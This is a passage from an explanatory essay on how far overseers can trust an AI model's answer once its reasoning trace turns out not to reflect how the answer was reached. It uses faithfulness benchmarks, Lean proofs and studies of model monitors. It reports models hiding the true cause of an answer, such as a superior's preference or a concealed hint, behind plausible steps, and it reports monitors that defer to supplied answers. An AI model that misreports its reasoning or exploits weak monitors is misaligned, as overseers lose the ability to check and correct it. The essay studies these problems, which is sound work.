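Suppose that the model is right on 80% of questions of this kind when nobody has told it which answer they prefer, and that the head of research is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently, that the overseer started with even odds, and that the model's switch to B merely repeats the head of research's opinion. Then the odds that A is safer are

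(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance.

Asking the model several more times without the note would add little, because it would tend to make the same mistake each time.

In the early-answer version, the overseer doesn't know how the model reached B, so whether they should believe it depends on what other evidence they have. If they have a record of the model's accuracy on this kind of question, they can be about as confident as that record warrants. If they were relying only on the steps as a report of how the model reached B, the argument for suspending judgement succeeds. They may also be justified in believing only part of the answer. A record of comparing counts correctly would justify believing that B caused fewer serious side effects, but not that B is safer once the patients who stopped early are taken into account.

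In the other-route version, the overseer should still believe that B is safer. They can no longer rely on the process that the steps described, but they have learned that the model compared how long patients went before a serious side effect, which is also a sound method. Their confidence might rise if they think this method is better. But they shouldn't treat the comparison of totals and the comparison of times as independent confirmations, since both use the same patients.

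This verdict relies on the overseer knowing how the model actually reached the answer. A real overseer who learned only that the model hadn't used the stated steps couldn't tell this version from the early-answer one. The main flaw in the argument for withdrawing trust is that it rests only on the steps not having produced the answer, when the verdict depends largely on which process produced it.

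### Overseers who are wrong about their own grounds

Sturgeon's milk taster case could complicate these verdicts. The taster didn't realize that his judgement rested on smell, so in Sturgeon's view, learning that his nose was blocked did not undercut it.

An overseer could also be mistaken about why they believe an answer, claiming to rely on the model's record when they were in fact persuaded by the fluent steps. On Sturgeon's account, learning that the steps are unfaithful would not undercut this overseer's belief. McGrath would disagree if the overseer had inferred the answer from the steps, because he holds that an inference from a bad premise is bad whatever the person thinks they are relying on.

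McGrath's view seems to fit overseers better, at least if they infer the answer from the fact that the model gave it. He points out that a listener who learns that a speaker was insincere can explain their doubt by talking only about the speaker, without mentioning their own mind. Similarly, an overseer can explain their doubt by saying that the model would have written convincing steps for B even if A were safer.

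An overseer might also make the opposite mistake, relying on the model's record while believing that the steps persuaded them. For Sturgeon, learning that the steps did not produce the answer undercuts this overseer's belief, even though the record it actually rests on is good. McGrath would call this higher-order defeat, since the overseer now has reason to think that their belief rests on something unreliable. On either view, the overseer should reconsider, and they can believe the answer again once they notice that they have a good record to rely on.

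Sturgeon and McGrath disagree about whether an overseer who misjudges their own grounds is still justified before correctly identifying them. Once the overseer has identified them, Sturgeon and McGrath should give the same verdicts. Their disagreement doesn't change which drug the evidence favours in any of the three versions.

### Losing the reasons without losing the answer

Someone who says "B is safer because of these steps" might mean that the steps led the model to choose B, or that the steps are good reasons to think B is safer. The discovery shows that the steps did not lead the model to choose B. Whether they are good reasons depends on the trial data and on what the steps leave out. B might still be the safer drug, with plenty of evidence for it, even if all four steps were bad reasons.

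An overseer can therefore give up "because of these steps" and keep "B is safer", as in the other-route version. But suppose the trial team discovers that twenty of the sixty serious side effects it counted on A were duplicates. An overseer who believes the answer because they followed the steps can see that the case has weakened, because a gap of forty to thirty would arise by chance in more than one trial in five. An overseer who relies on the model's record can't tell whether the correction affects the answer without asking the model again with the new figures.

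## How often answers with unfaithful reasoning are correct

So far we have used an invented value, 0.5, for *n*, the share of answers with unfaithful traces that are right. Researchers can measure *n* by checking, for a large number of answers, whether the trace was faithful and whether the answer was right.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, did this for 1,183 traces from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 378 questions covered logic, algebra, popular misconceptions and very hard biomedical problems. Two experts read each trace and judged whether it reflected how the model had reached its answer. They were instructed not to judge whether the answer was correct.

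| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful trace | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Unfaithful trace | 185 | 204 | 48% |
| All traces | 790 | 393 | 67% |

Nearly half of the answers with unfaithful traces were right, including some with very strange reasoning. One question asked for the surname of a New Yorker called "Bernie" who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. The model correctly chose Goetz, who shot four people on the subway in 1984. In its trace, the model linked the name to a 1987 subway incident in which a woman bit a man.

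### From 67% to 48%

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence:

odds of a right answer afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how common unfaithful traces are among right answers and among wrong ones.

1. Before learning anything about the trace, the overseer puts the odds at 790 to 393, or about 2.01 to 1. This is the 67% in the table.
2. Of the 790 right answers, 185 had unfaithful traces, or 23.4%.
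3. Of the 393 wrong answers, 204 had unfaithful traces, or 51.9%.
4. The likelihood ratio is 0.234 ÷ 0.519 ≈ 0.45.
5. The new odds are 2.01 × 0.45 ≈ 0.91 to 1, a 48% chance.

An overseer can also apply the ratio of 0.45 to a different starting confidence. If the model's record on similar questions justifies 90% confidence, multiplying by the ratio lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is 80%. A starting confidence of 98% falls to about 96%, and 50% falls to 31%. These results assume that the ratio carries over to other models and questions, which is doubtful.

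Shen and colleagues describe the link between faithfulness and correctness as weak, with a correlation of 0.286 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The faithfulness label is a poor way to sort right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who rejected every answer with an unfaithful trace would throw out 185 right answers along with 204 wrong ones, and would still accept 189 wrong ones. But accuracy falls from 67% when the trace is faithful to 48% when it is unfaithful, which is a big enough difference to change many decisions.

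It doesn't necessarily make another answer more likely, though. If an answer to a four-option question has a 48% chance of being right, the other three share the remaining 52%, so it will usually still be the most likely answer. With only two options, such as drug A and drug B, 48% leaves the overseer with close to even odds.

### What the labels measure

The two experts couldn't see how the models had reached their answers, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, and arguments that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. Skipped steps were the most common sign. The experts agreed closely after discussing difficult cases and discarding those they couldn't settle. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria identify reasoning that misdescribes the model's process.

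Some of the labels are hard to understand. One model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that the word didn't stand for anything. The experts marked the trace as unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it doesn't seem to overturn anything.

More importantly, a skipped step or a contradiction is a flaw in an argument, whether or not that argument produced the answer. The ratio of 0.45 therefore partly measures how well bad arguments predict wrong answers. An overseer who has already become less confident because of a gap in a trace shouldn't lower their confidence again when someone labels the trace unfaithful because of the same gap. In the drug case, the overseer found the four steps sensible, so the experts might well have labelled that trace faithful.

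### What the averages hide

The counts also mix easy and hard questions. Difficulty affects accuracy, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* showed that it also affects how much a model relies on its written steps. Shen and colleagues found unfaithful traces on 18% of the easy logic questions and 38% of the hard ones.

Those two rates could produce a gap in accuracy without any direct link between faithfulness and correctness. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the models get 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, whether or not the trace is faithful. (These accuracies are invented.) Answers with faithful traces would then be right 68% of the time, and answers with unfaithful traces 56%. The observed gap is more than twice this 12-point difference, so differences in difficulty like these could explain a good part of it but not all.

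The two small open models gave 141 of the 204 answers that were wrong and had unfaithful traces, while the two commercial models gave 388 of the 605 that were right and had faithful traces. Some of what the faithfulness label seems to show about an answer therefore only reflects which model wrote it, which an overseer normally knows already. All four models are also old now, and a newer model's mistakes may cluster differently.

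### Lost support or contrary evidence?

The gap between 76% and 48% could mean that the unfaithful traces failed to help, or that they were a sign of something going wrong. To tell which with the formula for undercutting, an overseer would need to know how often the same model would have answered the same questions correctly without a trace. Shen and colleagues' counts don't include this.

Suppose someone asked the models again about the questions on which they had written unfaithful traces, this time without letting them reason in writing.

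- If they were right 48% of the time, the unfaithful reasoning had added nothing. Discovering that a trace was unfaithful would remove the support it had seemed to give, and no more.
- If they were right 60% of the time, the answers with unfaithful traces were worse than bare answers. The discovery would then also be evidence against the answer, perhaps because the model had argued itself into a mistake.
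- If they were right 35% of the time, writing the trace had helped even though the trace misdescribed the process. The answer would deserve more trust than a bare one.

Other research suggests that accuracy without written reasoning could vary widely. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the answer given without reasoning stayed the same throughout the trace in about half of the multiple-choice examples, so accuracy on those examples was the same with and without the reasoning. But in one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model was right only 2% of the time before it had written any steps, 53% after three steps, and 99% after the complete chain. On a task like that, an answer that did not depend on the written reasoning would almost certainly be wrong.

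### Dependence that the steps don't explain

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, which found no consistent link with correctness, measures unfaithfulness without asking anyone whether a trace looks honest. A second language model reads the trace and lists, for each step and for the final answer, which earlier steps it logically needs. The researchers then compute the original model's word-by-word predictions for that step or answer in three situations:

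- The model sees the question and every earlier step.
- It sees the question and only the steps that the list says it needs.
- It sees only the question.

Let *D*₁ be how much the predictions differ between the first two situations, and *D*₂ how much they differ between the last two. *D*₁ is the model's dependence on steps that shouldn't matter, and *D*₂ is its dependence on the steps that should. Then

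unfaithfulness = *D*₁ ÷ (*D*₁ + *D*₂).

The researchers calculate this for the answer alone and for the whole trace, where they add up the values for all the steps and the answer.

In one example, a model had to find the area of a circle from its equation. It completed the square, found the radius and correctly answered 25π. Unfaithfulness was 4.7% for the whole trace (*D*₁ = 6.54, *D*₂ = 133) and practically zero for the answer alone. The researchers then privately told the model that an expert said the answer was 25π, and told it not to mention this. It wrote another valid four-step solution and gave the same correct answer, but the answer's unfaithfulness rose to 12.5%.

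The main experiments used two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder Omni-MATH-2, and a set of questions that require combining several facts, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B. The figures for errors are the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the probability that it has a lower score. The figures for uncertainty are rank correlations between unfaithfulness and how widely the model spread its probabilities while writing the answer.

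| | Answer's unfaithfulness and errors | Answer's unfaithfulness and uncertainty | Whole trace's unfaithfulness and errors | Whole trace's unfaithfulness and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.18 | 0.09 |

The links between unfaithful reasoning and errors are small and vary in direction. In mathematics, wrong answers may still have a slight tendency toward less faithful traces. The figure for the whole trace was between 0.14 and 0.22 for every model on both mathematics sets, so the wrong answer had the higher score in roughly 57% to 61% of pairs. But the figure fell to 0.08 on MATH when the researchers didn't prescribe a format for Qwen3-30B's reasoning, and it was negative for three of the four models on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

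The link between the answer's unfaithfulness and uncertainty is much clearer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across all the models and sets. Part of this link could come from how the measure works. If a model gives "25π" a high probability whichever steps it is given, its uncertainty and *D*₁ will both be small. Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error, so unfaithfulness can correlate with uncertainty without correlating with wrong answers.

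This measure also fails to detect the problem in the early-answer version of the drug case. If the model can already answer "B" from the trial data, removing the steps will hardly change its predictions for the answer. *D*₁ and *D*₂ will both be close to zero, so their ratio will provide little evidence about whether the model used its trace.

### A test that rewards following a mistake

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on seven kinds of task, from computer code to legal decisions. For each of 7,186 problems, they had another model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's trace, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They used only cases where the planted argument contradicted the position the model had taken on its own.

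They called the model faithful on a problem if its reasoning and answer agreed, or it explained any change of position, both before and after they planted the argument. The planted argument also had to change the position taken in the model's reasoning or in its answer. The models failed at least one of these conditions in 49.7% of cases.

Han and colleagues then tested whether accuracy correlated with faithfulness across model-task pairs, after removing the average differences between models and between tasks. The correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. They conclude that accuracy is not a reliable stand-in for faithfulness.

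Their definition makes a strong link between faithfulness and correctness unlikely. It counts a model as faithful if it accepts the planted mistake and carries it through to the wrong answer, and as unfaithful if it silently returns to the right answer. Under the third condition, a model that points out the mistake and then returns to its original position is also unfaithful, because the planted argument did not change its conclusion. When Kang and colleagues altered a number in a model's addition, the model openly corrected the error in most cases, which is what an overseer would want.

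The correlation also compares groups of answers, while the overseer wants to know about a single answer. Suppose two models each write unfaithful traces half the time. The first is right on 98% of questions when its trace is faithful and 82% when it isn't, and the second is right on 70% and 50%. Overall, the first model is 90% accurate and the second 60%, so comparing the models shows no link between unfaithfulness and accuracy. Yet an overseer should be 16 points less confident in the first model's answer when its trace is unfaithful than when it is faithful, and 20 points less confident in the second's.

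Across all the models and questions in *FaithCoT-Bench*, answers with unfaithful traces were wrong more often, but comparing models can suggest the opposite. On algebra problems, Qwen was right more often than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%), even though a larger share of its traces was unfaithful (26% against 22%).

An interval that includes zero also does not rule out a link. This one reaches 0.31, so it is consistent with a modest positive link as well as a slight negative one.

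### When unfaithful answers are nearly always right

Some definitions of unfaithfulness largely determine how often unfaithful answers are correct. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) counts a model as unfaithful when it gives a correct final answer after a wrong or contradictory trace. Every unfaithful answer is correct by that definition, so an overseer can't learn anything from the share that are correct.

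Tests that alter the reasoning and count an unchanged answer as unfaithful may also flag correct answers more often than wrong ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that correct answers are more likely to persist when the reasoning behind them is disturbed, and uses this difference to help choose among a model's answers.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran a similar test on 100 grade-school math problems. Each model answered each problem once with a trace and once with only a number. If the two answers matched, Mehta counted the trace as unfaithful, on the grounds that the model hadn't needed it.

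DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98 of the 100 problems right with a trace, and its answers with and without a trace matched on 56. Even if both of its mistakes with a trace were among those 56, it was right on 54 of them, or 96%. These figures also provide the baseline missing from *FaithCoT-Bench*. Without a trace, the model got only 54 to 58 of the problems right. Its answers without a trace were therefore unreliable in general, but nearly all of those that matched its answers with a trace were right.

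The results for the other models are harder to trust. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored only 78%, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B did better on grade-school problems in Jia and Mu's experiments. The program that extracted the final numbers may have misread some of them, and a misread number would also look like an answer that the reasoning had changed.

Mehta mainly asked whether faithfulness improves with *self-consistency*, a method that samples several traces and takes the most common answer. For Claude, the share of traces that changed the answer rose from 27% with one sample to 89% with five, while accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to reason several times. But each trace is a separate attempt with the same settings, so drawing more shouldn't change the average. The jump more likely comes from a measurement problem, and the fall in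 accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more faithful reasoning makes answers worse.

In the early-answer version of the drug case, Mehta's test would probably mark the trace as unfaithful, because the model would answer "B" with or without the four steps. If DeepSeek's results on grade-school problems carried over, an overseer who was initially 98% confident that the answer was correct should still be at least 96% confident.

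## Checking the stated argument on its own merits

Accuracy figures like these are most useful when an overseer can't judge the argument. If the overseer can check all of it, they may not need to know how the model reached its answer. Of the four grounds for believing that drug B is safer, following the argument is the only one that doesn't depend on the model, provided the argument is complete.

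In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, which an internal version of its Astra model had found. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model then turned each argument into a proof that a computer could check. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* adds that each solution came with a chain-of-thought walkthrough. If one of these walkthroughs turned out to be unfaithful, and the model had reached the proof by another route, the account of the discovery would need correcting but the theorem would be just as secure.

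### Proofs that a computer has checked

OpenAI's computer-checked proofs use a program called Lean. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a part of Lean called the kernel tests whether the proof follows the rules of logic. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it independently. The kernel gives the same result whether the model found the steps through insight, by trying thousands of variants, or by working backwards from a hint.

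In October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts, on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn ones did not. Three papers are too few to compare error rates, but Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

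Lean can't establish whether the theorem in the code is the one the author claims to have proved. The Xena post illustrates this with a short piece of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would find the mistake, but a misstatement that happens to be true could be proved without anyone noticing the error.

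Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a valid proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's code required the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for 20 and for every other even target from 6 upwards. Six separate kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the statement it proves is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

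Someone who reads Lean well could catch both mistakes. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes the code (*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*). Checking a statement by reading it gets harder as theorems get bigger. One AI-generated statement of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

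Sometimes the code omits the main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it proved the conjecture.

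The code could also exploit a flaw in Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code meant to trick the user, and recommends a stricter checking tool for them. Karazoupis's supposed proof of Goldbach's conjecture passed that tool too, because the trick was in the statement being proved.

The proof that people read can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A model that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. This resembles the other-route version of the drug case. The theorem is still proved, so the mismatch doesn't matter to someone who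 only wants to know whether it is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version.

### Learning from an author you don't trust

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By a sceptic's standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them. That seems right, but the authority is Lean, whose reliability doesn't depend on whether the model described its reasoning accurately.

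Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof *transferable* if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert doesn't need to know how the author produced those steps. Easwaran points out that a reader can therefore learn a lot from a proof even if they don't trust the person who presents it. He also argues that mathematicians expect published proofs to be transferable.

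People make mistakes when they check arguments. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) notes that a reader can in principle replicate a mathematical paper by reading it, yet mathematicians know that the published literature contains errors. But a reader can miss an error in a proof just as easily whether or not the proof reflects the reasoning that produced the conclusion.

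Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. This may well be true of what mathematicians want from proofs in general, but an overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true still needs little more than a checked proof of the right statement.

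### Checkers that already know the answer

Most arguments from models are in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check, so someone has to read them. The reader is often another model, and models can be poor judges, like the jury of models that accepted an invalid argument about a memory error. Their verdicts can also depend on something other than the argument.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied this with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Three leading models each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, two models separately debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite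 a false step.

Eight models then acted as monitors and flagged the solutions that they thought contained a false step. The researchers scored them by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two shares:

- the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags
- the share of sound solutions that it leaves alone

A monitor that guesses at random or flags everything scores about 0.5. The only DeepSeek monitor flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the sound ones, so it scored 0.525.

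The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 when they saw only the question and the solution, and 0.796 when they were also given the correct answer and told it was correct. This increase doesn't show that they got better at checking reasoning, because a rule that ignores the reasoning would have scored higher. Flagging a solution whenever its final answer is wrong catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (78%) and raises no false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.888. However, this rule misses all 24 solutions that reach the right answer through a false step.

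The monitors' improvement came mostly from the same shortcut. Given the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, though with so few solutions this drop could be chance. They also remained poor at finding the error, naming the first false step in only 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%.

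Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of the supplied answer directly by keeping each solution the same and changing what they told seven of the monitors. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own answer as the known correct one. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer to compare with.

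In 177 cases, a monitor pinpointed the false step in a solution without being given an answer. It then approved 98 of those solutions when researchers told it that the wrong answer was correct, and two when they gave it the true answer.

Conversely, the monitors flagged sound solutions more often, by 58 percentage points, when the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labels show no error.

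Yeadon and colleagues note that relying on the supplied answer isn't necessarily irrational. If that answer is reliable, a solution that disagrees with it must contain a mistake. But an overseer may mistake the monitor's verdict for independent evidence. If the overseer tells a monitor that B is known to be safer and the monitor then approves the four steps, that approval mostly reflects the overseer's own opinion.

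Reference answers can be wrong too. The researchers closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged that 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. A stronger monitor offers little protection against such errors. Claude Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy, 0.844, when monitors weren't given a reference answer. It flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers in that setting, but only 19% when the researchers told it that those answers were right.

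Even an independent monitor's approval is only moderate evidence that an argument is sound. In this collection, 55% of the solutions had no false step. If a monitor with average scores approves a solution without knowing the answer, the chance that the solution is sound rises to about 68%, or to about 81% if Fable 5 approves it.

### False steps and unfaithful steps

Yeadon and colleagues' labels record whether the steps are true, not whether the model used them to reach its answer. The drug case shows that a trace can have false steps or unused steps without having both faults.

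| | The trace describes how the model chose B | The trace doesn't describe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step is sound** | The model compared sixty side effects with thirty and wrote that down | The model compared times to the first serious side effect, then wrote a correct comparison of totals |
| **A step is false** | The model misread forty side effects on A as sixty and relied on that figure | The model took B from the note, then misreported a count while arguing for it |

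A false step in the physics solutions was a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than an unfaithful trace was in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Overall, 65% of the physics solutions had the right answer, but only 22% of the solutions with a false step did. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, 67% of all answers were right, compared with 48% of those with unfaithful traces. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions. The physics labellers could also see the correct answers, which may have made them more likely to miss false steps in solutions that ended correctly.

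A false step doesn't always ruin an argument. In eight of the 24 solutions, the model made the mistake in a line of thought that it later dropped or repaired. In seven, the mistake was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation error that didn't change the answer. One model used the same wrong factor in two parts of a calculation, and the errors cancelled out.

Only two of the 24 solutions gave no valid argument for the answer. Part of one question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In the other solution, the model had to count how many of certain values lay below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85,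 but the count was still right because both are below 14.

Faithfulness matters again once an overseer finds a mistake like the one about the violin. If the trace is faithful, the model confused two quantities and reached the right answer by luck. If it is unfaithful, the model may have known about the added mass and written down a bad reason for a well-founded answer. An overseer who finds an argument sound can ignore how the model reached its answer, but one who finds it unsound may have more reason to trust the answer if the argument didn't produce it.

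### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

A reader could check all four steps of the case for drug B, find nothing wrong, and still be misled if the case left out that the trial file records six deaths on B and none on A. In a valid proof, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, whatever the author left out.

Some evidence in mathematics has the same weakness, and Easwaran's main example is a fast test of whether a large number is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the large number is prime, every smaller number passes. If it isn't, at most a quarter of them do, so ten random picks would all pass less than once in a million times.

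A reader who repeats all ten calculations still can't tell how strong the evidence is, because that depends on whether the author picked the numbers at random. For example, 65 is 5 × 13, so it isn't prime, but six of the 64 smaller numbers pass the test: 1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64. Four numbers picked at random would all pass only about once in 13,000 tries, but someone who wanted to present 65 as prime could list 8, 18, 47 and 57, and every calculation would be correct. A single number that fails proves that 65 isn't prime, however the author chose it.

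Easwaran thinks this is why mathematicians don't accept such tests as proofs. Don Fallis replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the value of transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians reject the tests outright. Whatever mathematicians should do, an overseer who reads a list of facts that a model has chosen is in much the same position as the reader of the list for 65.

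In the earlier drug example, three accurately reported measures that favoured B justified 93% confidence if the model had chosen them without looking at the results, but only 62% if it had searched for measures that favoured B. An overseer who can open the trial file doesn't have to work out which happened. Suppose, as before, that the trial has ten independent measures, each with a 70% chance of favouring the safer drug. The overseer starts with even odds and reads the seven measures the model didn't mention.

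- If five of the seven favour B, the total is eight to two, and the odds that B is safer are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1.
- If only two of the seven favour B, the total is five to five, and the odds are even.

The three facts in the trace are true in both cases. Once the overseer has all ten results, the model's reasons for picking those three no longer affect the odds.

Committing to a measure before the results come in also limits selection. Clinical trials usually name their main measure in advance. If this trial had named serious side effects, the model could not have chosen that comparison on the grounds that it favoured B. A second trial would also help. M-Phi's *Deductive proofs* (2012) suggests that replication may be the empirical sciences' counterpart to transferability.

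Step 4 raises a different problem: it weighs mild complaints against serious side effects, and the file doesn't contain a correct weight. The overseer can still work out how much the answer depends on the weight. Suppose that 90 patients stopped taking B early and 50 stopped taking A (both numbers are invented), and count each early stop as a fraction *w* of a serious side effect. The total harm is 60 + 50*w* for A and 30 + 90*w* for B, so B is safer if *w* is below 0.75. Few doctors would count nausea as three quarters of a serious side effect. The overseer can therefore accept this part of step 4 even if the model wrote it to please the head of research.

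If 300 patients had stopped taking B early, B would be safer only if *w* were below 0.12, and sensible doctors could disagree about whether it is. An overseer who accepted the model's view in that case would be relying on its judgement, and in the note version that judgement may have changed with the head of research's preference.

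## What overseers should do when they learn the reasoning was not the cause

An overseer who can check the whole argument for an answer can ignore how the model reached it. But most overseers have only a few minutes, part of the evidence, and a reasoning trace they now know did not produce the answer. Researchers disagree about what such a trace is still useful for.

### Stop relying on traces, or keep reading them

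Barez and colleagues recommend against treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further verification. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call for the kinds of test described earlier, in which researchers edit the steps or alter the model's internal activity. They warn that an edited trace may be so unlike the model's normal writing that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone. They also suggest training a second model to distinguish traces that caused an answer from plausible ones that didn't. A trace could pass all these tests and still omit other causes of the answer.

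Barez and colleagues don't want people to stop reading traces, which can help experts check a model's work. They also discuss the view that an unfaithful explanation can be good enough. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine, and the explanation could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that doctors may trust such explanations too much and miss systematic errors. Which side is right depends on whether the doctor can check the textbook reasoning against the patient, since an explanation the doctor can't check offers only reassurance.

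Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that reasoning traces are incomplete but think that reading them is a valuable extra layer of safety. They argue that it can work because a model has to write its reasoning down on hard enough tasks, and often does so on easier ones anyway. They consider the second reason less robust, and they warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, because a model may do the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

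The two positions are compatible if a trace is better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If a model writes "Let's hack", its overseer has good reason to investigate, even if the trace leaves out much else. Four sensible steps in favour of drug B are much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Saying exactly what a test has shown

Li and colleagues, who tested a jury of models on security flaws, propose a different response. They distinguish four properties of a trace, each of which needs its own evidence, because they think people too often establish one and then claim another.

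| Property | Question | In the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can anyone see the reasoning? | The overseer can read four steps |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | Did the model choose B in the way the steps describe? |
| Behavioral monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect what it is looking for better than a simple baseline can? | Could a reader tell that a note had swayed the answer? |
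| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Could they find where the note takes effect? |

Their security study shows that a monitor can fail even when unfaithful reasoning is not the obstacle. When the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated step was somewhat connected to the answer. Yet the jury did worse than it would have by calling every analysis correct. Across the three models whose analyses it graded, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people agreed moderately well on the main model's analyses, so the material wasn't impossible to judge.

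*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. A trace may lack the necessary information, contain it in a form that readers can't follow, or contain it clearly but be misjudged by the monitor. The jury's mistakes look like the third kind. A trace that omits the note about the head of research is the first kind, so a better reader wouldn't help much.

In their other study, Li and colleagues told a DeepSeek model that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. The model chose that option on 112 of 398 questions. The researchers then gave 22 cases, half of them swayed by the professor, to GPT-5.4, which classified them all correctly. But GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped.

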